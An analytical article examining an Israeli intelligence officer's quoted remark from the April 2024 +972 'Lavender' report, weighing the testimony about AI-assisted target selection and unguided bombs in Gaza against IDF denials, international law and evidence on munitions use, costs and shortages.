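# "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people": the Lavender quote, its source and its spread

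## What the source said in the April 2024 report

"You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people" is a remark about Israel's bombing of Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, attributed it to an Israeli intelligence officer whom he calls only C. +972 Magazine published the article on 3 April 2024 together with Local Call, its Hebrew-language sister site. C. gave two reasons: "it's very expensive for the country and there's a shortage [of those bombs]." An editor added the bracketed words to specify what was in short supply. The insertion is almost certainly right, since a shortage of all bombs would be no reason to save the expensive ones in particular.

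The "unimportant people" were men whom the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) suspected of being low-ranking militants. C. was explaining why the IDF used cheap bombs on their homes.

On 7 October 2023 militants led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted 240. Israel responded by going to war in Gaza, and in the first six weeks it killed some 15,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry. Abraham's article is about how the IDF found people to bomb in those weeks. His sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked first-hand with the AI systems that the IDF used to pick out people to kill. Abraham says that B. was a senior officer and that A. worked in a target operation room. He says only that C. used "various automated programs" during the war, and doesn't give C.'s rank, unit or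 dates of service.

### From a rating to a strike

In earlier wars, the officers said, the IDF bombed only senior commanders in their homes. Staff built the case against each man by hand, and the list had a few dozen names. After 7 October the IDF made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, regardless of rank, which meant tens of thousands of people. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

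Lavender, a machine-learning system, supplied the names. Its developers trained it on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same characteristics, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers decided how high a rating made someone a target. The list grew when they lowered that threshold, and B. said it reached 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. From then on, the officers said, they could adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the evidence behind a name, though the IDF says an analyst examines every target independently.

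The only remaining check was whether the target was male. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list meant the machine had probably made a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, and listening to a voice was enough to check the target's sex. An officer then added the man to tracking software. One such program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a tracked man entered his family home, and they marked the house for bombing.

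The remaining decisions were which bomb to use and whether the strike would kill too many civilians. The IDF had set a fixed number of civilians whom officers could knowingly kill along with one junior militant. One source remembered the limit as up to 20 and another as up to 15. A. recalled a limit of 20 for most of his service. B. said that it was 15 in the first week, fell to five, which made strikes difficult because a whole family at home would exceed it, and then rose again. B. also said that officers hardly counted the people in a house in the first week, so the early limit may have restrained very little. Software estimated how many people were in each house, but the officers said it was often wrong. Sometimes the target was out when the bomb fell.

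### The reported rule on weapons

C.'s remark was about the choice of bomb. The officers said the IDF used unguided bombs, commonly called "dumb" bombs, against junior militants. These bombs cannot change course after release, and one could bring down a whole house on everyone inside. The alternative was what one source called a "floor bomb", a more precise and more expensive weapon that does less damage around its target.

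That source said that if a junior militant lived in a building of only a few floors, officers could destroy it with an unguided bomb and kill everyone in it. If he lived in a high-rise, they left him alone, because the IDF did not want to use an expensive floor bomb on him. Abraham does not explain why a high-rise required a floor bomb, which could hit a single floor. The likely reason is the limit on civilian deaths, since bringing down a tower would kill far more than 15 or 20 people.

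C. used "unimportant" to mean low in military rank, and rank also governed much else in the process. The officers said that the IDF on several occasions approved the killing of more than 100 civilians to kill a battalion or brigade commander. Another officer thought that only a senior commander was worth an analyst's time to verify, and said that with a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". A man of low rank therefore got a cheaper bomb and a more cursory check of whether he was a militant. In the IDF's own sample, about one name in ten was wrong, so some of the "unimportant people" were not militants, though C. was not talking about civilians as a class. In this remark, C. does not mention the relatives who died in the same house.

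B. made a similar remark about a different group. He said that when officers lowered Lavender's threshold, it began to mark police and civil defence workers, "on whom it would be a shame to waste bombs". B. meant that such people were not worth bombing at all because they posed little danger to soldiers, while C. was talking about people the IDF did bomb and how much it was willing to spend on them.

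The officers said Lavender rated people, and none of them said it chose bombs. Abraham describes the choice of weapon as a later stage and attributes the preference for cheap bombs to the army. But Lavender did affect how many people there were to bomb. C. said that if officers called off one strike, they moved to the next target, because "You have another 36,000 waiting." A list that long would strain any stock of guided bombs, so the automation may well have made the shortage worse, though that is an inference C. did not make.

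Another officer, E., describes a "munitions economy" in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). E. says the IDF feared a second war, against Hezbollah in Lebanon, and wanted to save bombs for it. This fits C.'s second reason well, but the saving E. describes took a different form. According to E., the IDF stopped the mass bombing of junior militants after the first week or two, mainly to avoid wasting bombs on them.

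E.'s dates are hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. The IDF gave its blanket approval for Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, which is when E. says the mass strikes ended. Another officer said that the tracking software did not cover everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, once Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. The officers may have served in different places and seen different parts of the campaign, but Abraham does not explain the discrepancy. The rule C. describes held in the early part of the war, but it can't be dated much more exactly. By April 2024, the sources said, the IDF was no longer mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. C. uses the present tense ("you don't want to"), though the practice had largely stopped by then.

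### "Preferred", "only" and "usually"

The article gives three accounts of how strict the rule was. In the summary near the top, Abraham writes that the army "preferred to only use" unguided weapons against junior militants. In the later passage on weapons, he cites three intelligence sources and writes that the IDF killed junior militants marked by Lavender "only" with such bombs. A few lines later, C. says that "we usually carried out the attacks with dumb bombs".

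Unlike "preferred" and "usually", "only" rules out exceptions, but it is Abraham's paraphrase of what three people told him. "Usually" is a direct quotation from C., who did the work. The same quotation opens with "It was like that with all the junior targets", which sounds stricter. Abraham does not print the question C. was answering, so "like that" could refer to the use of unguided bombs. It could equally refer to the procedure C. goes on to describe, in which the only remaining question was whether the expected civilian deaths allowed the attack. The second reading is more consistent, because under the first C. says both "all" and "usually" of the same thing within three sentences. On this evidence, unguided bombs were the normal weapon for these strikes, but it would be risky to claim that officers never used another. The floor-bomb rule only partly supports this, because it rests on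 a single source and concerns strikes that the IDF did not carry out.

The Guardian published its own article, by Bethan McKernan and Harry Davies, on the same day. In +972, Abraham attributes both the "unimportant people" remark and the later passage about destroying houses to C, while McKernan and Davies attribute them to two different intelligence officers. The passage about houses is also worded differently: in +972 an unguided bomb meant "literally destroying the whole house on top of its occupants", and in the Guardian it meant "literally dropping the whole house on its occupants". The meaning is the same, so the difference in wording suggests that two people translated one Hebrew sentence. A search of Local Call did not find the Hebrew wording, so it is unclear whether "unimportant" translates a colder word, a milder one, or one closer to "low-level".

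The disagreement over speakers matters more than the one over wording, because it affects how many officers described the practice. +972 attributes both passages to C., while the Guardian attributes them to two officers, one giving the reason for the practice and the other the result. Abraham's version in +972 deserves more trust here, because he dealt with the sources himself and gave each a fixed letter. The Guardian's reporters worked from accounts he had collected and did not use letters. With every speaker anonymous, they could easily have written "another" by mistake, so it is safer to count both passages as the account of one witness.

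### How far the testimony can be trusted

The two articles do not corroborate each other, because everything they say about C. comes from one reporter's interviews. +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) reported the next day. The Guardian's decision to publish shows only that a second newsroom found the material credible.

Abraham said in a December 2025 interview, published as +972 Magazine's *PODCAST TRANSCRIPT*, that when he has only testimony he wants at least three sources for a claim, often four or five, and has sometimes had as many as twelve. The claim about unguided bombs has three, so it just meets that standard. The reasons given for it have less support. Only C. explicitly mentions the cost to the country, though the three sources also said the motive was to save expensive weapons, and E. independently mentions the need to save bombs. Abraham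 also obtained slides and footage of a 2023 lecture by an Israeli intelligence commander about a system that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants. These are good evidence that the IDF had such a system, but he cites no document for the rule on weapons.

The witnesses are more credible because they took part in the strikes themselves and several admitted to conduct that reflects badly on them. Abraham told Democracy Now!, an American news programme, that he had spoken with members of the military who were "shocked by committing atrocities". He later said, as *+972 and Local Call*, an article by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), also reports, that some of his sources are whistleblowers who believe they took part in crimes, while others see nothing wrong with what they did and talk freely when an Israeli journalist telephones. C. could belong to either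 group or fall somewhere between them. The matter-of-fact tone of C.'s remark fits the second group a little better, and an officer who saw no problem would have less reason than a whistleblower to make a story more damning. But this is weak evidence, because C. is known only from a few printed sentences.

Abraham said in the podcast interview that a conversation with a source can last four to six hours, that most of it never appears, and that he chooses the subject of the story. He openly aims to expose war crimes, and +972, a non-profit magazine that Palestinian and Israeli journalists run together, openly opposes the occupation. None of this makes the quotation doubtful, but readers have C.'s most striking sentence without what C. said before and after it.

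The Israeli military censor may have removed more. Israeli law requires news outlets to submit articles with new information on security matters to the censor before publishing them. Abraham described an officer going through a text by telephone, paragraph by paragraph, and ordering deletions. The law also forbids outlets from revealing whether the censor cut anything, or what it cut. The censor reviews articles for secrets rather than accuracy, so its clearance is not official confirmation, although it is sometimes taken as such.

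Abraham answers readers who distrust anonymous sources by saying that larger outlets have often confirmed his reporting later. His example from this article is the limit of up to 20 civilians per junior militant, which he says The New York Times went on to confirm. If so, that supports the officers' reliability, because it concerns the same strikes and the same weeks. It does not confirm what they said about the choice of bomb. The evidence for that in the April 2024 articles is C.'s account, the accounts of two or three other officers who described the same practice, and Abraham's word that they were in a position to know.

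## The Israeli military's denials and the law on choosing a bomb

In April 2024 the IDF answered the officers' account in two written replies. Abraham quotes the first piecemeal in +972 Magazine. The IDF sent the second, longer reply to the Guardian and posted it on its own website. In his passage on weapons, Abraham quotes an army spokesperson who told CNN in December 2023 that the army was "devoting vast resources to minimizing harm" to civilians, but he includes no IDF answer to C.

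In its reply to +972, the IDF denied having a kill list and denied using AI to "incriminate" people, the Israeli army's word for establishing that someone is a militant. It called its software "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", so it accepted that software plays some part in it. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) contains a longer, firmer reply. In the opening sentence, which is missing from the IDF's website, the IDF calls some of the claims "baseless in fact" and attributes others to "a flawed understanding of IDF directives and international law". Claims of the second kind could be factually correct, and the IDF didn't say which claims it meant.

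In the longer reply, the IDF says that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Nadav Shoshani, an IDF spokesman, repeated this on 7 April. The news agency UPI (2024) could not see what distinction he was drawing, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target. The IDF also says in its reply that anyone identified as a member of an armed wing is a lawful target. If the database holds the names of suspected members, only confirmation separates them from lawful targets, and the dispute is about how much the analysts did to confirm membership.

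The IDF's directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and Shoshani added that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve it. The officers said that their check in the first weeks of the war was to confirm that the target was a man. These accounts could both be true if the directives were not followed. The IDF (2024) described its procedures at greater length on 18 June 2024, on a page it updated on 19 October 2026, and this is its most recent known statement on Lavender. There the IDF calls Lavender "a general-purpose database" and says that nobody can become a target merely by being in it. But it doesn't say how long analysts spent on a name in October 2023 or how many names they rejected, and either figure would help to establish whether they followed the directives.

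The IDF also says that it assesses the expected civilian harm for each strike, not "categorically". This contradicts the officers, who remembered a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant. Another spokesman, Lt. Col. Peter Lerner, denied specific figures on X. The Washington Times (2024), which misspells his name, quotes him as writing that no member of Hamas "was automatically approved for attack with an expected 15-20 casualties", and that the IDF targeted no member with 100 casualties expected. The denial about 100 casualties contradicts B., who said of a strike on a battalion commander in December 2023 that "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians". The denial about 15 to 20 depends on the word "automatically". If an officer compared an estimate with a limit and then signed, the approval wasn't automatic, even if nobody ever refused a strike under the limit.

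Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, also described a standing limit on civilian deaths. Citing numerous soldiers, it put the limit at about 15 civilians for one low-level member of Hamas, according to the NZ Herald. A military can set such a limit and still complete paperwork for every strike. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI helped give mass bombing the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions.

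Finally, the IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. This denial is relevant because the officers described a policy under which tens of thousands of men could be bombed at home. But B. spoke of thousands killed, and the IDF doesn't deny in either reply that it bombed junior militants in their family homes.

### Whether Lavender is AI

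The IDF's broadest denial is that it has no AI system that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in 2023, before the war, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an elite IDF intelligence unit, described such a system in a talk at Tel Aviv University under the name "Col. Yoav". Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him describing "a system that knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. He said it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks.

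The Jerusalem Post quotes the colonel describing the method. The unit starts from a known group, works out its members' close contacts, calculates the relevant features and ranks people by them. +972 quotes him on a further step: "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He said the unit had used the system in the May 2021 war in Gaza, and he emphasised that "people of flesh and blood" take the decisions. But a score for how closely someone resembles known militants is still a prediction of whether that person is one. Israeli media reported the lecture at the time, so this evidence does not depend on Abraham's anonymous officers.

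The lecture is weaker evidence about Lavender in particular, because reports of it don't give the system that name. +972 refers only to machines "like Lavender", and says that Lavender "was developed to create human targets in the current war", whereas the colonel's system was already in use in 2021. They could be versions of one system or separate systems. The lecture still makes the general denial very hard to believe, unless the IDF had stopped using a tool that its own specialists called one of their most significant.

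The IDF's later wording is easier to defend. On the page it updated in October 2026, the IDF rejects as false the claim that Lavender and the Gospel, a similar system for buildings, use AI "to autonomously select strike targets". The officers never said that Lavender ordered strikes by itself. The IDF also says there that Lavender "complements existing processes for identifying terror operatives", which is close to what the officers said it was for.

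Some outside analysts think the two accounts are compatible. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, an article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott reads the IDF as describing what the software was designed to do and the officers as describing how they used it in the first weeks. He says people define the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine finds Gazans who fit them. He adds that the IDF doesn't explicitly deny the 20-second checks. To show how rushed the work was, he cites the Israeli air force's figure of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. That pace does suggest haste, but those hours came before the IDF gave blanket approval to Lavender's lists, so the figure is poor evidence of how officers checked the names on them.

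Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a reply below the article that Elliott had treated anonymous testimony as fact. Cox also pointed out that not every strike needs a lawyer's review or a formal estimate of civilian harm. The Israeli historian Adam Raz wrote in a 2026 essay that the few testimonies on these systems conflict. The officers Abraham quotes do differ on dates and on the civilian limit, but none disputes that Lavender rated people.

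In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Noah Sylvia doubts the IDF's description. Sylvia writes that the number of targets struck lends weight to the argument that people were not thoroughly analysing each one. Sylvia adds that even if the IDF were right, a tool that only finds correlations in intelligence would count as a "decision support system", and analysts would still have to understand how it made its connections and how reliable they were. This seems right, and it makes the word "database" less important than the IDF's replies suggest, because a database that proposes names can produce the same mistakes as an "AI system" if nobody checks them.

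### The IDF's answer on bombs

At the end of its longer reply, the IDF says that it reviews each target and "chooses the proper munition in accordance with operational and humanitarian considerations". It lists the structure of the target, its surroundings, nearby civilians and critical infrastructure. The list ends with "and more" and does not mention the price of the bomb or the rank of the target.

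This contradicts C. on money, but it is much less clear that it contradicts C. on the shortage, because the number of guided bombs left in store is an operational consideration in the normal sense of the term. Some of the officers' account fits the IDF's list. They said that the height of the building and the number of civilians inside decided whether a strike could go ahead, and both are on the list or close to it. Price may have mattered only after that, when someone picked the bomb. It would be odd if price never mattered, since Sylvia writes that large air-dropped bombs are typically the first choice of munition because of their cost.

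The IDF then defends unguided bombs as standard weapons in developed militaries. Brig. Gen. Omer Tischler, the air force's chief of staff, had said much the same thing on 27 December 2023. Marc Garlasco, who once led targeting teams at the Pentagon, disputes this in *Legal Questions Answered and Unanswered in Israel's Air War in Gaza* (2024). He writes that only about 6 percent of the bombs dropped on Iraq in 1991 were guided, but that every bomb NATO dropped on Libya in 2011 was. His main example of an air force that still relies on unguided bombs is Russia's, in Syria.

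Israel's past practice also makes the IDF's position harder to defend. During an earlier war in Gaza, Amir Rapaport wrote in *Are Israel's Munitions in Gaza Too Precise?* that all of the air force's munitions had satellite guidance kits, and he called precise weapons "an operational requirement" against an enemy in a crowded civilian area. If he was right, unguided bombs were not standard for Israel in Gaza at the time, and its practice changed after October 2023. The shortage C. described would explain the change, and so would the far greater number of targets.

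The IDF says its pilots are accurate with unguided bombs because the aircraft calculates a specific release point. The calculation uses factors such as speed, height and wind, but the bomb's course can't be corrected after release. Garlasco accepts that this method is far more accurate than the carpet bombing of Vietnam. He gives a margin of error of about 5 metres for a satellite-guided bomb and says an unguided one can miss by up to 30 metres, which in Gaza may mean hitting the house next door. None of this addresses C.'s account, in which the bombs hit the intended house and brought it down on everyone inside.

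Finally, the IDF says that "in any event" the "clear majority" of the munitions it used were guided. It gives no number or dates, and it doesn't break the total down by type of target. The claim could be true even if nearly all the bombs dropped on junior militants were unguided. The IDF doesn't say whether guided bombs were running short or whether it kept them for senior commanders, which are the main questions C.'s remark raises. The page it updated in October 2026 doesn't discuss the choice of bomb.

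The IDF admitted to choosing badly in one case, a strike on the Maghazi refugee camp. Garlasco reports that the strike killed 70 civilians and that the IDF found it had used the wrong weapon. The IDF released its findings the day after Tischler told the public that the air force selected "the right munitions to minimize collateral damage". The admission doesn't support C.'s explanation, because the IDF admitted to a mistake, not a policy of saving money, but it shows that the procedure described in the reply could fail.

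### Whether an attacker may save its guided bombs

No treaty obliges an air force to use guided bombs. The closest rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions in choosing its weapons and methods so as to avoid or at least minimize civilian deaths. Israel has not joined the protocol. But in its study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts this duty among the rules that bind every state, and gives the use of precision weapons as one example of how to meet it. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, also accepts the duty as customary law.

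The argument is over the word "feasible", which lawyers usually take to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The article in JUSTICE argues that what is feasible depends on the scale of the war, and that a short, limited operation differs from the war that began in October 2023. *The “Swords of Iron” War and International Law* (2023), a paper from the Kohelet Policy Forum, a conservative Israeli think tank, argues more broadly that the law of war was never meant to hold states to the minimum force necessary. A group of experts convened at Harvard took a middle position in their 2009 manual on air and missile warfare. They found no specific obligation to use guided weapons, but added that in some situations an attacker can't meet its other duties without them.

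On this reading, the shortage C. described is a better reason than the expense. An army that expects a second war, as E. said the IDF did, has a military reason to save some guided bombs for it. Expense is harder to defend as a military consideration, although the price of a guided bomb affects how many an army can own. The treaty doesn't mention cost, and it would be strange to read "feasible" as letting a rich state accept more dead civilians simply to save money.

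Garlasco said he was "shocked" to hear a general defend unguided bombs in a city, given how well the United States had supplied Israel with precision weapons, including thousands designed to limit the damage around a target. But C. said there was a shortage, which would weaken Garlasco's argument if true. A shortage would also be the IDF's best legal defence of the practice, yet the IDF did not mention one in its reply. It may not have wanted Hezbollah to know, or there may have been no shortage.

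Even a real shortage would not settle the question, because an attacker can also wait, strike somewhere else or not strike. Sylvia treats the choice of weapon, timing and location as one decision. A. said the IDF bombed men in their homes "as a first option" because they were easier to find there. If the officers' account of high-rises is right, the IDF could also choose not to strike when the right bomb cost too much.

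Guidance alone would not have saved many of the families either, because a guided bomb of the same weight, dropped on the same small house, would probably kill the same people. Sylvia makes the general point that a precise weapon is not necessarily discriminate, and the Belgian research group GRIP (2025) argues that using powerful bombs in populated areas breaks the law even when they are guided. The Oman Observer's *Israel's use of precision bombs could be a war crime* (2024) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, took a similar view of Israel's guided bombs. It is fairer to compare the unguided bombs with a smaller weapon such as the "floor bomb", which the officers said the IDF had but would not use on junior militants.

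A separate rule forbids indiscriminate attacks. *Targeting in an Urban Environment*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, gives the example of blindly firing unguided munitions into an area where civilians and military targets are mixed. C., by contrast, described a bomb aimed at one chosen house, so the duty to take precautions is the better basis for a legal complaint.

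Even with the best weapon available, an attacker must also comply with proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Olivia Flasch, a lawyer who has advised the UN, explained in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that killing the "mastermind" of an armed group offers a high military advantage when it would probably end the war. The same reasoning does not apply to rank-and-file fighters.

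C.'s remark is most damaging legally under the proportionality rule, which lets an attacker knowingly kill fewer civilians when the target is low-ranking. In the practice C. described, the army used a bomb that killed more civilians because the target was low-ranking. Peter Gersten, an American general quoted by +972, said that in the war against Islamic State the permitted number of civilian deaths for a low-level commander was "typically zero", and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. Those limits were American policy, not law, but they show how few civilian deaths another military would accept to kill such a target.

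The IDF is right that the legality of a commander's decision depends on what was known before the strike, not on the result. But the commander needs a reasonable estimate of how many people are in the house, and B. said that in the first week "you didn't really count people".

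## What other evidence shows about the bombs

C. claimed that the IDF used unguided bombs widely, that guided bombs were scarce, and that a target's rank decided which kind the IDF dropped. An American intelligence estimate supports the claim about wide use. Officers who spoke to The New York Times described a shortage, but dated it to November 2023, several weeks into the war. No known testimony, document or strike investigation independent of Abraham's sources supports the claim about rank.

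### What a guidance kit changes

Many guided bombs are ordinary bombs with a kit attached. The American kit that Israel uses, the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), is a tail section with a satellite navigation receiver, motion sensors and a steering mechanism. It fits standard bombs of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pounds. According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU- 31/32/38*, half of the bombs with this kit land within 5 metres of the aim point, or within 30 metres if the satellite signal fails. Unguided bombs have no standard figure because their accuracy depends heavily on the height, speed and angle of the drop. Garlasco estimated that they could miss by up to 30 metres.

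A JDAM guidance kit doesn't change a bomb's explosive, so a guided bomb can destroy a house as thoroughly as an unguided one of the same weight. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), a New York Times investigation of the air campaign, describes such a strike on 10 October 2023. The bomb flattened a three-storey building with five apartments and a car workshop, killing Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and 20 members of his extended family. The reporters identified the weapon as a one-ton bomb with a JDAM kit, based on a fin that the family said it had found in the rubble.

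Sparing the people around a target usually takes a smaller bomb. One example is the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided weapon in the 250-pound class. Its size lowers the risk to bystanders, according to the U.S. Air Force's *GBU-39B Small Diameter Bomb Weapon System*. HigherGov's *Small Diameter Bomb*, a page on the American defence budget, describes a variant whose carbon-fibre case disintegrates in the explosion, producing fewer fragments. The officer who spoke of a "floor bomb" didn't name a model and may have meant a different weapon.

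American budget prices give a rough idea of what the bombs cost, though Israel may pay more or less. Trevithick (2020), in *Here Is What Each Of The Pentagon’s Air-Launched Missiles And Bombs*, lists $4,000 for an unguided 500-pound bomb, $16,000 for an unguided 2,000-pound bomb, about $21,000 for a JDAM kit and $39,000 for a Small Diameter Bomb. The table illustrates these prices by applying them to 1,000 strikes with one bomb each. It does not estimate what Israel spent or saved.

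| Bomb | Price of one | Price of 1,000 | Extra cost over unguided 500-pound bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-pound, unguided | $4,000 | $4 million | none |
| 2,000-pound, unguided | $16,000 | $16 million | $12 million |
| 500-pound with JDAM kit | $25,000 | $25 million | $21 million |
| 2,000-pound with JDAM kit | $37,000 | $37 million | $33 million |
| Small Diameter Bomb | $39,000 | $39 million | $35 million |

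Guiding 1,000 bombs of either size therefore costs an extra $21 million. Kits have since become more expensive. The Department of the Air Force's *FY 2026 President's Budget* sets aside $126.4 million for 1,500 of them. Dividing the whole budget line by the number of kits gives about $84,000 each, and at that price the extra cost would be $84 million.

C. was right that guided bombs cost much more, since a guidance kit makes a 500-pound bomb about six times as expensive. It is less clear that the difference was "very expensive for the country". James Joyner, in *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas*, a post on the American political blog Outside the Beltway, thought it unsurprising that a country without a trillion-dollar defence budget should ration precision weapons. But B. spoke of thousands of people killed, and at the older price, kits would have added $63 million for 3,000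 strikes and $777 million even for all 37,000 names on Lavender's list. Finding 37,000 kits within weeks would have been harder than paying for them, since the American air force plans to buy 1,500 in the whole of 2026.

### How much of the bombing was unguided

The best public estimate comes from American intelligence. In December 2023, Bertrand and Lillis's *Nearly half of the Israeli munitions dropped on Gaza are imprecise* reported for CNN that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, had concluded that 40 to 45 percent of the 29,000 air-to-ground munitions Israel had used since 7 October were unguided. Its sources were three people who had seen the assessment. +972 cites only the top of that range. ABC News' *Amid outcry over civilian casualties in Gaza* reports that an American official confirmed the range. The IDF didn't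 dispute it. Its spokesman Nir Dinar first told CNN, "We do not address the type of munitions used", and later said that the choice depended on the target, the operational need and the effort to reduce harm to civilians.

That is between 11,600 and 13,050 unguided munitions and between 15,950 and 17,400 guided ones. Guided weapons made up 55 to 60 percent of the total, a majority, though not obviously the "clear majority" that the IDF claimed in April 2024. The IDF's claim may also cover a longer period. According to Kingsley, Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks and fewer than that in the next eight months combined. The two statements are compatible, because a somewhat higher proportion of guided weapons after December could have raised the overall share.

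The American count probably ends some time before CNN published it, since Kingsley's total for seven weeks is already slightly higher. It also covers all air-to-ground munitions, which would include guided missiles as well as bombs. If it does include missiles, the unguided share of the bombs alone was higher than 40 to 45 percent.

Neither the estimate nor the IDF's claim shows which weapons the IDF used on junior militants, so neither can confirm or refute what C. said about them. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of the 29,000 munitions hit the homes of junior militants. The overall unguided share would be 40 to 45 percent if all 10,000 were unguided along with 8 to 16 percent of the other 19,000, or if none of the 10,000 were unguided but 61 to 69 percent of the others were.

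The experts who commented disagreed about how bad the estimated share of unguided bombs was. Steve Ganyard, a former Marine Corps fighter pilot, told ABC News that 55 to 60 percent would be a higher share of precision weapons than any country had ever used in urban warfare. His comparison covers only urban warfare, while Garlasco's was with NATO's campaign in Libya, where every bomb was guided but much of the bombing was outside cities. Garlasco also pointed out to Bertrand and Lillis that the United States had phased out its unguided bombs over the previous decade.

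An American official told them that Israeli pilots released unguided bombs in a steep dive, close to the target, and that the US government believed this made the bombs about as precise as guided ones. Garlasco answered that the accuracy could change greatly from one moment to the next because there were so many variables. If the official was right, C.'s account is more believable, because the practice C. described only works if an unguided bomb can reliably hit one chosen house.

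### Whether guided bombs ran short

Two Israeli officers told Kingsley's team that by November 2023 the air force had used so many one-ton bombs that it was running short of guidance kits, forcing pilots to rely on unguided bombs. Two American military officials briefed on Israel's arsenal said it was also increasingly dependent on Vietnam-era bombs, which can fail to explode.

This is the strongest support for any part of C.'s explanation, because the officers both reported a shortage and gave it as the reason for using unguided bombs. However, they were anonymous, and the team interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, so they could be among the six who spoke to Abraham. The American officials weren't among Abraham's six, but they spoke about old bombs rather than kits.

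The timing of the shortage doesn't easily fit C.'s account. According to E., the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, in October, before the shortage that these officers described. Israeli pilots seem to have carried unguided bombs by then. Brian Castner, a weapons specialist at Amnesty International, told Bertrand and Lillis that in October the Israeli air force had posted photographs of jets with what looked like M117s, an old type of unguided bomb. There are at least three ways to reconcile the accounts. The strikes C. took part in may have continued into November, as the other officers' dates suggest. The IDF may have begun saving kits before they ran low, which fits its fear of a war with Hezbollah. Or C. may have learned of the shortage later in the war and used it to explain an earlier practice. The published testimony doesn't rule out any of these.

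American deliveries fell far short of replacing the guided munitions Israel used. Bertrand and Lillis report that the United States sent about 3,000 JDAMs between the start of the war and mid-December. That is less than a fifth of the 15,950 to 17,400 guided munitions in the intelligence estimate, although some of those would have used other guidance systems. In November, Washington told Congress that it planned to transfer $320 million worth of Spice kits, which do a similar job. It also supplied 5,000 unguided 500-pound bombs, so the deliveries increased both the number of kits and the number of bombs that needed them.

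Noah Sylvia took a different view of the stocks in an early RUSI commentary, *Israel's Targeting AI*. Sylvia wrote that Israel had "massive quantities of precision munitions" despite its extensive use of unguided ones, and could therefore limit or expand the destruction at will. But Sylvia gave no figure, and even a very large stock could shrink quickly when an air force fires nearly 30,000 munitions in seven weeks. The two officers' account deserves more weight because it is more specific and comes from inside the military. Israel has not published stock figures that would settle the matter.

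The shortage may also have been narrower than C. implied. JDAM kits come in different versions for different sizes of bomb, and the officers connected the shortage with one-ton bombs, so the IDF may not have been short of smaller guided weapons, such as the "floor bomb". The IDF's own choices also helped cause the shortage. Bombs of 1,000 and 2,000 pounds made up 90 percent of the munitions it dropped in the first two weeks, and two senior Israeli officials told Kingsley's team that the air force used one-ton bombs to bring down whole office towers even when a smaller weapon could have killed the target.

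Lucy Suchman, who studies military technology, quotes the IDF spokesman Daniel Hagari as saying of the bombing in October 2023 that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy." If that was the general attitude, the IDF might have used unguided bombs freely even if it had plenty of guidance kits.

### Whether rank decided the bomb

C.'s claim about rank is what makes the quotation so shocking, and it has the least support. Kingsley's investigation was a likely place to find more. The team reviewed dozens of military records and spoke to more than 25 people who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. It found that the IDF sometimes dropped unguided or 2,000-pound bombs when a smaller or more precise weapon would have been feasible, but it did not report that anyone chose the bomb according to the target's rank. This is only slight evidence against the claim, because the published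 article was about the loosening of the rules in general and the reporters may never have asked about rank.

Individual strikes don't settle whether C.'s claim is true. Al-Najjar was a senior commander and the bomb that killed him was guided, as C.'s account would predict, but one strike on a senior commander doesn't show how the IDF treated junior militants. Amnesty International found that the Israeli military had used JDAMs on two homes in October 2023, killing 43 members of two families, according to Common Dreams. Those strikes would be exceptions to the practice C. described if the intended targets were junior militants, but consistent with it if they were senior. To test the claim, an investigator would need the type of bomb and the rank of the intended target for a large number of strikes. Investigators can sometimes identify the bomb from fragments, but the target's rank is in the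 IDF's records, and even in al-Najjar's case the IDF confirmed only that it had targeted a member of Islamic Jihad.

The IDF did take rank into account when deciding how many civilians a strike could endanger. Kingsley reports that senior commanders occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians. On 5 November 2023 the military leadership began to require special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. If kits were short, someone had to decide which targets would get them, and the IDF could easily have used rank for that decision too.

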